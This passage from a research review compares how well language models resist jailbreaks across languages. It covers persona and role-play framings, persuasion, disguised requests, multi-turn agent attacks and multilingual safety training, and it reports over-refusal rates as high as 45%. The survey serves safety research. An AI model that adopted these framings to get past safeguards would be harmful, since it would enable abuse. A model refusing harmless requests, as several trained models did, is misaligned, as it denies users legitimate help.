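| Gemma4-12B | 7.89% | 9.43% | 51.79% |

The selected units clearly matter for safety, but it's less clear that this is because they pass on safety information. The researchers chose them for their large effect on answers, so disabling them should disrupt a model more than disabling random units. A fairer control would use units with an equally large effect whether thinking is on or off. Gemma4 still did almost as well on school mathematics without the selected units, so disabling them didn't cause general damage, but the researchers acknowledge that some of the units may help pass on reasoning of every kind.

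### Training answers to match the reasoning

*ACTR* also includes a training method. For each harmful query, the model writes eight traces, each followed by an answer, and GPT-4o-mini labels each trace and each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid. The reward is 1 if the trace and answer are both safe or both unsafe, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then favours the attempts that score above the average of the eight, and changes only the selected units. An unsafe trace followed by an unsafe answer therefore gets the same reward as a safe trace followed by a refusal.

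The models still became much safer. The researchers also trained the same number of randomly chosen units in the same way. Attack success rates are measured on MultiJail, and refusals of harmless requests on XSTest, a set of English prompts that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Model and units trained | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 15.46% | 4.4% |
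| Qwen3-8B, random | 1.90% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, selected | 1.63% | 6.4% |
| Gemma4-12B, none | 7.89% | 4.8% |
| Gemma4-12B, random | 1.86% | 46.8% |
| Gemma4-12B, selected | 1.72% | 4.8% |

Training random units reduced harmful answers almost as much as training the selected units, but made the models refuse about half of the harmless requests. The choice of units therefore matters mainly for avoiding over-refusal, which is a large practical advantage. The fall in harmful answers is weak evidence that the selected units play a special role.

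The English results raise another doubt. Qwen3's attack success rate in English fell from 11.75% to 0.63%, although the training included no English prompts and only one of its 37 harmful English answers had come after a safe trace. Making answers match safe traces could have prevented only that one. The training must also have made the model more cautious in general, perhaps because a safe trace with a refusal was the easiest way to get the reward. The think gap score roughly halved in both models, but the paper doesn't report the score for the models with randomly chosen units, so the drop may have little to do with the improvement.

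The gains extended to four languages outside the training data. Qwen3's attack success rate fell from 62.86% to 1.27% in Swahili, from 12.70% to 0.63% in Javanese, from 11.75% to 0.95% in Bulgarian and from 6.67% to 2.22% in Vietnamese. Gemma4's rate fell less, from 8.25% to 3.49% in Swahili and from 10.79% to 8.57% in Javanese.

The Swahili result for Qwen3 is striking because the model's original rate in Swahili was more than twice as high as in any other language tested. It suggests the model already had most of what it needed to refuse in Swahili, as Aziz's steering results also suggest for other models. But the researchers measured over-refusal only on XSTest, so Qwen3 may now also refuse many harmless requests in Swahili.

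## Do personas, role-play and other framings weaken refusals more in some languages?

Personas and other persuasive framings make models answer harmful requests far more often, but they aren't consistently more effective in low-resource languages. In several recent tests they worked less well outside English, sometimes because the model refused more often and sometimes because it accepted the request but answered badly. Bad answers would stop protecting people if the model got better at the language.

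### Personas and toxicity in English

In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 90 personas and asked it in English for comments about countries, religions, professions and other groups. Most of the requests were for negative comments. They recorded how often it responded instead of declining, and an automatic scorer rated the most toxic of its replies from 0 to 1.

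| Persona | Toxicity | Responded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 17% |
| "A normal person" | 0.14 | 38% |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 96% |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 52% |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 86% |

The hostile personas raised toxicity up to sixfold. The persona "a normal person" also tripled the response rate but barely changed the toxicity, so a persona can weaken refusals without making the model hostile. The toxic responses were offensive remarks rather than help with crimes, and the model is now very old. Later work found larger effects on harmful questions.

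### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for what changes inside a model when it takes on a character. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They also collected answers from each model as its ordinary self, which they call the Assistant. The axis is the difference between the average activations in the two cases:

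axis = mean(default answers) − mean(fully role-played answers)

Activations further along the axis are closer to the default character. The method resembles the one for finding a refusal direction, but it compares characters instead of harmful and harmless requests.

The researchers then paired harmful questions with personas likely to answer them. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions alone. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant end made harmful answers much less common. The models mostly steered the conversation towards something harmless instead of refusing, so refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models.

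Moving away from the default Assistant character does not by itself make a model's answers harmful. In another test, Qwen3-32B played a role in one turn and received an unrelated harmful question in the next. It gave more harmful answers after roles further from the Assistant, but the correlation was only moderate. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

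Lu and colleagues also used the axis as a defence, which they call activation capping. It sets a minimum, τ, for how far the activations h must reach along the axis:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis scaled to a length of 1. If τ is 10 and the activations reach only 6, the formula adds the missing 4. If they already reach 12, it changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers to persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four ability tests.

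All of these experiments were in English. The results may differ in other languages, because the axis seems to come largely from pretraining. When the researchers steered two models that had not yet had any assistant training, the models more often described themselves as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants. If the default character comes from pretraining text, it may be less developed in languages with little of that text.

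### The default character in 31 languages

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) calculates a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. It uses 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol translated. The axes' cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish.

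Noise doesn't explain the low figure for Swahili. Agreement between two separate runs was 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili. If both languages had the same true axis, noise of that size would lower the similarity between them only to about √(0.97 × 0.89), or 0.93. Translation errors are harder to rule out, because no native speakers checked the prompts and two runs with the same faulty translation would still agree.

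The differences follow the amount of text available in each language:

| | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the English axis | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Answers that fully adopted the role | 82% | 68% | 38% |

The axis was also shorter in lower-resource languages, so the model's default and role-played answers were less distinct. The main trends also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B. Chinese was an exception, with the longest axis of all but a similarity of only 0.62 to the English axis.

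The researchers then measured where the model's ordinary answers fall along the English axis and found that they lie closer to the role-playing end in lower-resource languages. Yoo and colleagues suggest that a persona prompt therefore needs to shift the model less in these languages, which might help explain why jailbreaks succeed more often in them. To test this, they measured how far the activations had moved from the default when the model gave harmful answers to a persona prompt. The activations had moved by 0.080 of their overall size in high-resource languages and 0.057 in low-resource ones. However, the margins of error overlap, and the high-resource figure comes from only two languages.

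The second row of the table shows that the model adopted roles less than half as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. This is evidence against the idea that low-resource languages make it easier to leave the default character. The model may have lacked the fluency to stay in character, or the judge may have had trouble recognising role-play in those languages.

English was the only language in which the model's ordinary answers already met the activation-capping minimum set from English data. The same cap would therefore alter ordinary answers in all 30 other languages, most of all in the low-resource ones.

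### Persona prompts and harmful requests in other languages

Yoo's group also tested harmful requests, combining MultiJail prompts in nine languages other than English with the role-play instruction that Deng and colleagues used. Qwen3-32B gave clear and useful help with the harmful requests in 51.1% of cases. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant end lowered the rate to 22.9%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 57.7%.

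Steering away from the Assistant along each language's own axis produced 2.1 points more harmful help than steering along the English axis. This difference is small given how much the axes differ, which suggests that the part they share causes most of the effect.

At least one language was far below the average. In Chinese, none of the unsteered replies reached the judge's highest level of harm, so the average share in the other eight languages must have been about 57%. The researchers suggest that Qwen's character in Chinese may be more inclined to follow rules. That could explain why the persona prompt failed in Chinese, but they didn't test it.

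This experiment doesn't show whether personas weaken refusals more in some languages. It has no plain requests for comparison, and the judge's lowest score covers both refusals and other harmless replies.

Very few experiments vary both the persona and the language of harmful requests, and the closest is still the one by Deng and colleagues from 2023. Their role-play instruction widened the percentage-point gap in unsafe replies between English and other languages for GPT-4 and slightly narrowed it for ChatGPT. It nearly erased the differences among the other languages. The table shows the share of requests that drew an unsafe reply in at least one of the three languages in each group.

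| Languages | ChatGPT, plain | ChatGPT, role-play | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 10.8% | 94.3% | 5.7% | 60.0% |
| Medium-resource | 27.0% | 94.3% | 9.2% | 59.7% |
| Low-resource | 35.2% | 96.5% | 22.9% | 68.6% |

ChatGPT's results left almost no room for differences between languages. GPT-4's did leave room, yet its gap between high- and low-resource languages halved, from 17.1 points to 8.6. Deng's group suggests that the instruction largely determines the model's decision, so the language has little effect.

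A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 often answered in English, whatever the language of the request. The instruction was always in English, and only the request after it was in another language. Yoo and colleagues found that this combination often made Qwen3 answer in English, so they translated the instruction as well.

Telling a model to act as a native speaker of a language is also no substitute for testing it in that language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared advice from models told to be native speakers of 12 languages with advice the models wrote in those languages. The personas' advice was more direct and less formal, and it recommended confrontation more often. The questions were about personal relationships, so the study doesn't show how such personas affect refusals.

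### A framing that lost strength outside English

More studies have combined language with framings other than personas. Addagada (2026), in *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound*, ran a pilot on two Google models with a framing that disguises harmful requests. There were 30 general requests and 30 about financial crime. The prompts stayed in English, and only the language required for the answer changed. These are the attack success rates:

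| Model and requests | Plain, English | Framed, English | Framed, Spanish | Framed, Hindi | Framed, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, general | 3.4% | 80.0% | 72.4% | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, general | 0.0% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, financial | 6.7% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 69.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, financial | 0.0% | 100.0% | 62.1% | 60.0% | 33.3% |

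The rate was below English in 11 of the 12 other conditions. In the twelfth, it was higher by a single reply.

The pilot has no plain requests with answers in Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, so it lacks one of the four cells needed to test for cancelling. This hardly matters here, because the framed rate limits how much the framing can have added. For Flash-Lite, the framing added 76.6 points to the English rate on general requests. The framed rate in Hindi was 46.7%, so the framing can't have added more than 46.7 points there, even if every plain request failed. By the same reasoning, the framing added fewer points than in English in ten of the twelve conditions.

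With only 30 requests in each cell, the individual figures are uncertain. On the general requests, only one of the six differences from English was statistically significant on its own. Addagada relies on the overall pattern, which would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time if the 12 comparisons were independent. They are not independent, because each set of three uses the same English result. But a repeat with 20 requests per cell showed the same pattern, and a judge from a different company agreed with the original judge on 93% of the replies.

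Addagada gives two explanations. The first is that the models complied but wrote vaguer or less complete answers in the other languages, which the judge counted as failures. The second is that the demand for another language made the models refuse more often. The first can't explain much of the most dramatic result, the fall from 100% to 33% in Arabic. When told to answer the financial requests in Spanish or Arabic, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in English 78% to 89% of the time, so poor Arabic was rarely the problem. The unusual demand for another language may have made the request look more suspicious. In that case, prompts written entirely in Arabic might not be refused as often.

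### How weak answers and ceilings imitate cancellation

As in Shen and colleagues' study, attack success depends on both refusal and relevance. A framing mainly changes how often the model refuses, while fluency mainly changes how often its answer is any use. In this invented example, the attack success rate is the product of the first two columns:

| | Not refused | Useful if not refused | Attack success rate |
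|---|---|---|---|
| English, plain | 2% | 95% | 1.9% |
| Hausa, plain | 20% | 50% | 10.0% |
| English, framed | 80% | 95% | 76.0% |
| Hausa, framed | 90% | 50% | 45.0% |

The framing raises the rate of useful answers by 74 points in English but only 35 in Hausa, even though the model refuses the framed request less often in Hausa (10% compared with 20%). If its Hausa improved until 95% of the answers it gives were useful, the rate for the framed request would rise from 45% to 85.5%, without any change in how often it refuses.

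*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much an attack's measured success rate can depend on the grader. Three graders scored the same 150 replies to requests in low-resource languages. One, which looked for refusal phrases, counted 96.0% as successful attacks, while the other two counted 62.7% and 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 replies from one model, Vicuna, they found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

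A ceiling can hide an effect even when every answer is fluent. Suppose the chance of a harmful answer is σ(x), where σ is the squeezing function from earlier sections, and x is −4 for a plain request in English and −2 in Swahili. Suppose also that a framing adds the same amount to x in both languages.

| | English | Swahili | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No framing | 1.8% | 11.9% | 10.1 |
| Framing adds 5 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 22.2 |
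| Framing adds 8 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 |

The underlying disadvantage of Swahili is the same in every row, but the gap first doubles and then almost disappears. A moderately strong framing can therefore seem to amplify the effect of language, and a very strong one can seem to cancel it.

A ceiling can narrow the gap in rates between English and a less safe language but can't reverse it, so it doesn't explain why the framing succeeded less often in Hindi and Arabic than in English.

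### Persuasion in Indian languages

*IndicSafeEval* tests both possibilities on a larger scale. The researchers rewrote 300 harmful questions with six kinds of persuasion, such as appeals to authority or logic, and gave them to five open models. With persuasion, the average attack success rate was 72.3% in Hindi, 66.5% in Marathi, 66.4% in Bengali, 66.2% in English and 58.6% in Punjabi. Only Hindi had a clearly higher rate than English, and Punjabi had a lower one.

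For three of the models, the researchers also measured how much persuasion raised the rate of harmful answers compared with plain requests, averaged over the four Indian languages. Subtracting that increase from the rate with persuasion gives the approximate rate for plain requests. The last column shows the increase as a share of the largest increase possible.

| Model | Plain | Persuasive | Points added | Share of remaining room |
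|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.6% | 77.7% | 39.1 | 64% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.3% | 73.9% | 31.6 | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 69.1% | 11.0 | 26% |

Persuasion raised the answer rate least in Llama, which already answered most plain requests. The researchers attribute this to the limited room for an increase, but that explains only part of it. Llama's rate could still have risen by 42 points, and persuasion achieved about a quarter of that, compared with more than half of the possible increase in the other two models.

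Weak answers may account for much of the rest. Only about a third of the unsuccessful attacks on Llama ended in a clear refusal. In the others, the model gave hints or incomplete help. The pattern is clearest in Punjabi, where Llama refused far fewer requests than in Bengali (3.4% compared with 14.4%), yet attacks produced harmful answers slightly less often (65.1% compared with 68.7%).

The results for Nanda, a model built mainly for Hindi and English, are harder to interpret. It gave harmful answers to 68.3% of the persuasive prompts in Hindi, compared with 26.1% in Bengali and 23.2% in Punjabi. The judge labelled more than half of the Bengali and Punjabi replies as refusals, so the difference may be real. But the judge's scale had no separate category for irrelevant replies, and a model that barely knows Punjabi would probably produce some.

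### Disguised requests compared with direct ones

Refusals of disguised requests rose in several languages in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, but direct requests gave a different pattern. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on both kinds in 12 languages, with 90 disguised requests from WildJailbreak. These are Llama's refusal rates in three of the languages:

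| | English | Bengali | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 97.5% | 80.6% | 69.5% |
| Disguised requests | 28.9% | 56.7% | 20.0% |

Bengali was less safe than English for direct requests but much safer for disguised ones. Llama refused both kinds of request less often in Turkish than in English, but the gap was 28 points for direct requests and 9 for disguised ones. Qwen refused 18.9% of disguised requests in English, 60.0% in Bengali and 58.9% in Hindi. Llama's refusal rate for disguised requests was only about 3 points higher in Hindi than in English, a difference that could easily be chance.

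The most likely explanation for this result is that a disguise such as role-play works less well when the model is less fluent in the language. A model that can't follow a long role-play scenario in Bengali may still detect the dangerous words in it. The models' poorer answers outside English can't explain the result, because the table counts refusals rather than rating answers. The limit on reply length can't explain it either, since a model usually refuses in its first sentences.

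Qwen was also more cautious in general in Bengali and Hindi, where it refused 23.7% and 19.8% of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, compared with 6.4% in English. Those increases of 13 to 17 points could explain some of the 40-point rise on disguised requests, but probably not all of it. The direct and disguised requests came from different benchmarks, so the comparison between the rows is only approximate.

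### Agents that face repeated attempts

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or web search. An automated attacker pursued 44 harmful goals over several turns, with up to ten separate attempts at each. The researchers tested three models in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu.

The study compared languages using a hazard ratio, which is the chance that the next attempt succeeds in a given language divided by the same chance in English, counting only goals that all earlier attempts failed to achieve. A ratio of 1.5 means that the chance is about 50% higher than in English. For GPT-5.1, no language differed clearly from English. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to break in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next was harder to break in Hindi and Telugu.

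Five of the 18 comparisons showed a clear difference, when chance alone would produce about one. Language mattered, but not in a consistent direction. French was among the weaker languages, while Telugu was never clearly weaker.

Poor ability doesn't seem to fully explain the missing pattern. On harmless versions of the tasks, all three models scored between 70% and 79% in every language. But those tasks involved a single instruction, and longer exchanges may be harder. The researchers read Qwen's conversations and found that it often used the right tools in Hindi and Telugu but got results that didn't achieve the harmful goal. These failures partly explain its lower hazard ratios.

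This is also one of the few studies to vary both reasoning and language. The researchers compared two versions of Qwen3-Next, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. The reasoning version completed 14.5% less of the harmful tasks in English, 14.4% less in Ukrainian and 12.5% less in Telugu. Reasoning seemed to help about as much in Telugu, the low-resource language, as in the other two. But the two versions were also trained differently, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. GPT-5.1 was safer with a medium amount of reasoning than with none or a large amount.

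A framing can also make a model safer. When instructed to behave safely, Qwen3-Next completed 33% to 41% less of the harmful tasks in every language. A separate moderation filter had a much less even effect, reducing completion by 12.5% in English but only 2.4% in Telugu.

### What better language ability might change

If framings work less well in some languages because models handle those languages badly, this protection should fade as the models improve. Several results support this explanation. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), human testers who spoke African languages got harmful replies 75.8% of the time over several turns, compared with 59.8% for automatically translated prompts. In Afrikaans, the rates were 89.4% and 69.4%. The gap may partly reflect people being more skilful at persuasion than the automated system, but the system's success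 did rise and fall with the quality of the translation. Tests that rely on machine translation, such as *IndicSafeEval*, could therefore understate how well a framing works for a native speaker.

Personas, too, work only if the model understands them. Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, told models to answer exam questions as an expert in the subject and gave the instruction in eight languages. Llama3-8B answered 54% of one set correctly with no persona. An English persona barely changed this, but a Khmer one lowered the score to 25%, about the same as guessing. Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model, scored 83% without a persona and 85% with either the English or the Khmer one. These were ordinary knowledge questions, but a harmful persona in Khmer might similarly confuse Llama3-8B and work on Qwen3-32B.

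*IndicSafeEval* found a hint of such a change. On persuasive requests about physical harm, the five smaller models were safer in Punjabi than in Hindi, with average attack success rates of 66.9% and 79.8%. GPT-4o mini, which probably knows Punjabi better than most of them, was less safe in Punjabi, with rates of 52.2% in Punjabi and 34.8% in Hindi. But Llama-3.3-70B, like the smaller models, was safer in Punjabi, so a larger model doesn't always lose the apparent protection. Weak Punjabi could also explain why harmful answers became more common when a model had to answer Punjabi requests in English.

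Fluency can't be the whole explanation, because framings can also work less well in languages that models know well. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), switching from English to Spanish lowered the attack success rate from 50.5% to 32.0% for Pixtral Large and from 18.1% to 11.2% for GPT-5, with no clear change for Claude. Different people rated the replies in each language, and the Spanish-speaking raters may have been more lenient. The researchers argue against this because attacks that relied on wording became less effective in Spanish while those that relied on images became more effective, and general leniency would have lowered both. Some persuasive wording may work best in the language it was written in. If so, attackers who write their own versions in Spanish could regain much of the difference.

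## What makes reasoning models safer across languages?

Training a model to reason about safety can make it refuse harmful requests in many languages, sometimes including languages missing from the training data. Translating the harmful requests seems to matter more than translating the reasoning, although only one small experiment has tested the two separately. The usual side effect is over-refusal, which several of the most promising studies didn't measure.

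### Teaching a model the rules

Ordinary safety training shows a model good and bad answers and leaves it to work out the rules behind them. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI developed for o1 and its other o-series reasoning models, teaches the rules directly. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
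2. It gives this model requests along with the relevant safety rules, and collects the reasoning traces and answers. Another model that has access to the rules filters out the poor ones.
3. It deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples. The traces still refer to the rules, so the model has to learn them by heart.
4. It uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, with a reward model that also has access to the rules.

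Nobody has to write the traces or answers by hand. In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

The method could carry over well to other languages, because a rule about weapons applies whatever language a request is in. In one of OpenAI's examples, o1 decodes a request written in a simple cipher in its trace, checks it against the rules and refuses. A request in Swahili poses a similar task, but a misread Swahili word can go undetected, while a mistake with a cipher usually produces nonsense. OpenAI's announcement reports strong generalization to unfamiliar safety scenarios but gives no results by language.

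Independent tests of GPT-OSS-20B, the open model that OpenAI trained with this method, provide some. *How I Aligned Your Model* used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, an English benchmark, to create a test in 60 languages, along with similarly worded harmless requests. These are the results for five open models:

| Model | Harmful answers, original English | Harmful answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
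|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

GPT-OSS-20B almost never gave a harmful answer, but it refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. On a second set of prompts in 44 languages, it refused 45.1% of the harmless requests. Qwen3.5-27B was about as safe on both sets but refused only 3.5% and 17.0% of the harmless requests, so a model doesn't need to refuse as often as GPT-OSS-20B does to be safe.

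Some of these refusals may be reasonable. Human raters agreed only 65% of the time that the supposedly harmless requests were harmless. If GPT-OSS-20B refused mainly the other 35%, most of its refusals on the first set would be reasonable. On the second set, at least 10 percentage points of its 45.1% refusal rate would still be over-refusal.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* also found GPT-OSS-20B very safe, with an attack success rate of no more than 2% in 12 European languages. Its refusals were almost always the same short English sentence, whatever the language of the request. This protects a Latvian speaker from harmful answers, but they may not be able to read the refusal.

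Neither study shows that safety reasoning learned in English carried over to the other languages, because OpenAI may have trained on safety examples in many of those languages. Testing this requires an experiment that controls the language of the training data.

### Does the safety reasoning have to be translated?

Al Sahili (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, ran such an experiment during a five-week project sprint run by BlueDot, an AI safety course provider. The experiment used STAR-1, the set of about 1,000 English examples of safety reasoning that Ri and colleagues also tested. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that already reasoned in the user's language. Al Sahili fine-tuned it on three versions of the data and tested it in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. The table shows the average share of safe replies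 on two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and JBB.

| Training data | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English requests, English reasoning | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated requests, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated requests, translated reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Al Sahili concludes that translating the reasoning matters, but it accounted for little of the improvement. Of the 45.2 points gained on StrongREJECT, English-only training added 28.6, translating the requests 14.5, and translating the reasoning 2.1. On JBB, translating the reasoning added 1.0 point. The 2.1-point gain could be due to chance, which could produce a difference of nearly 3 points even with all 313 StrongREJECT prompts in five languages.

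The model trained on translated reasoning often did better than the English-only model even on English requests. Al Sahili suggests that varied wording may have taught the model a more general safety procedure. The translated versions may also have contained more examples in total, which could have helped regardless of language.

This model was a favourable case for translated reasoning because it tended to reason in the user's language, which English traces didn't match. Models that reason in English might benefit even less. The experiment also didn't test for over-refusal, a serious omission because the original STAR-1 data made Qwen3-8B refuse far more harmless requests in Ri's tests.

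### Learning from the model's own English reasoning

Another approach makes a model's English reasoning the teacher. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, used two copies of the same model. The student receives a harmful request in Bengali, for example. The teacher receives the same request with its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training then changes the student so that its next-word probabilities move closer to the teacher's:

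loss = average over tokens of w × D(student, teacher)

D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and w gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for safety:

w = (teacher's certainty) × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's top choice)

Suppose the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and its top choice is a word that begins a refusal. If the student gives that word a probability of 10%, the weight is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the student already gives it 95%, the weight is only 0.045. (The researchers then rescale the weights within each answer.)

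Qin and colleagues trained models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested them on MultiJail in ten languages. They also varied what the teacher received. The table shows the average share of replies that were unsafe or invalid, so the rates are higher than ordinary attack success rates.

| What the teacher received | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.7% | 21.2% |
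| English version of the request | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Instruction to reason in English | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| A ready-made refusal | 11.7% | 11.6% |

Adding the instruction to reason reduced failures by about 5 points in both models. This is some of the best evidence that English reasoning can help other languages, though here it helps as a source of training data. Simply prompting models to "think in English" has had mixed results. The reasoning doesn't have to be in English. When Qwen3-8B's teacher reasoned in Chinese, the failure rate was 11.8%.

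Training with both kinds of information left Llama-3-8B's score on a multilingual knowledge test unchanged at 48%, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 65% to 67%. Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal instead lowered Llama's score to 19%. Guessing among the test's four choices would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers to many questions. The main experiments didn't measure over-refusal.

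The gains extended to languages outside the training data, but unevenly. Llama-3-8B's failure rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese. Qwen3-8B's fell only from 94.9% to 63.8% in Swahili, even in the better of two versions of the method. Most of its remaining failures were invalid replies, in which the model reasoned safely in English but couldn't write a proper answer in Swahili. Only 6.7% of all its replies were unsafe.

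Self-distillation also outperformed MPO, a method by Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) that uses a model's safety in its dominant language to make it safer in other languages. After MPO, failure rates averaged 12.4% in Qwen3-8B and 11.8% in Llama-3-8B. Both methods require a model to already be safe in its dominant language, so neither would help a model much if it is least safe in English.

### Copying a reasoning model's answers without its reasoning

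If a model learns only the answers of a safer reasoning model, it can become less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected OpenAI o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 XSafety prompts in ten languages. They fine-tuned three smaller models on the answers, without any reasoning traces, and tested them on MultiJail. o1-mini itself had an attack success rate of only 3.1%, but the rate rose in all three students:

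| Student | Before training | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increase for Llama could be chance, but the other two held up when the researchers repeated the training.

About a third of o1-mini's answers were what the researchers call boundary responses, which engage with a sensitive topic but stay safe, for example by discussing controversial history. Removing them from the training data made Llama and Qwen3 safer than they were before training. A likely explanation is that boundary responses taught the student models to engage with sensitive requests without teaching them how o1-mini decided where to stop. This is unconfirmed because the study didn't train any students on o1-mini's reasoning.

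The training also lowered the students' scores on grade-school math problems by 5 to 8 points, and the scores stayed well below their original level even after training on only simple refusals. The researchers didn't report over-refusal.

Swahili and Javanese were missing from the training data, and how training affected safety in these languages depended on the model. Llama became slightly safer in both. Before training, 87% of Qwen3-8B's Swahili replies were invalid. Training made more of them coherent, but also more of them unsafe.

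The 87% figure seems to conflict with *ACTR*, which reported that Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of the same Swahili prompts. If 87% of replies were invalid, at most 13% could have been harmful. The two studies may have used different thinking modes, or their judges may have treated nonsense differently. Part of the large improvement that *ACTR* reported in Swahili might therefore be in coherence rather than safety.

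### Refusal training in one language or twelve

Ordinary refusal training can also reach new languages without any safety reasoning. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* started with two Llama 3.1 models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to teach the models to refuse again, with 2,889 pairs of answers per language. These are the attack success rates afterwards, averaged over six high-resource European languages and six with less data (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian):

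| Training languages | 8B, high-resource | 8B, less data | 70B, high-resource | 70B, less data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All twelve | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

English-only training removed most of the harmful answers in every language. The researchers' conclusion that it isn't enough rests mainly on the 70B model, which still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian. In the 8B model, English-only training worked better than training on all twelve languages in the group with less data. It also led to slightly fewer harmful answers in Latvian than training on Latvian alone (6.2% compared with 8.1%).

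The 8B model may have achieved this partly by switching to English. After English-only training, the share of its answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model kept answering in the user's language, so its results are a better test of whether safety carries over. But the twelve-language version had twelve times as many examples as the English-only one, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data.

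Neither model's score on a multilingual knowledge test changed by more than 1 point in any language. The evaluation didn't measure over-refusal, even though training the models only on harmful requests could easily have made them too cautious.

Latvian also has far more training data than languages such as Hausa. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), training Qwen3-8B only on high-resource languages left an attack success rate of 23.4% on MultiJail. The paper's own method trains the parts of the model that handle safety in several languages, and the paper reports that this keeps over-refusal close to its original level.

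### Training on templates in many languages

Collecting harmful requests in dozens of languages is hard, partly because the models that could translate them often refuse. *How I Aligned Your Model* gets around this by separating a request's wording from the words that make it harmful. For example, "Where can I buy ___ online?" is harmless, so a model will translate it. Another step then fills the blank with something dangerous or with something ordinary, such as a bicycle. For some requests, it uses people, groups or events from the local culture. Other models check the results.

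The method expanded 2,500 English prompts into MSafeTemp, a training set of more than a million prompts in 44 languages. The same process, applied to different prompts, produced the 60-language test used to evaluate GPT-OSS-20B. Every template also has harmless versions, so a model can learn from the data when to answer as well as when to refuse.

The researchers fine-tuned several small models on refusals and ordinary helpful answers, then applied direct preference optimisation to the models' own replies. Each cell below gives the rate before training, after fine-tuning and after both steps.

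| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
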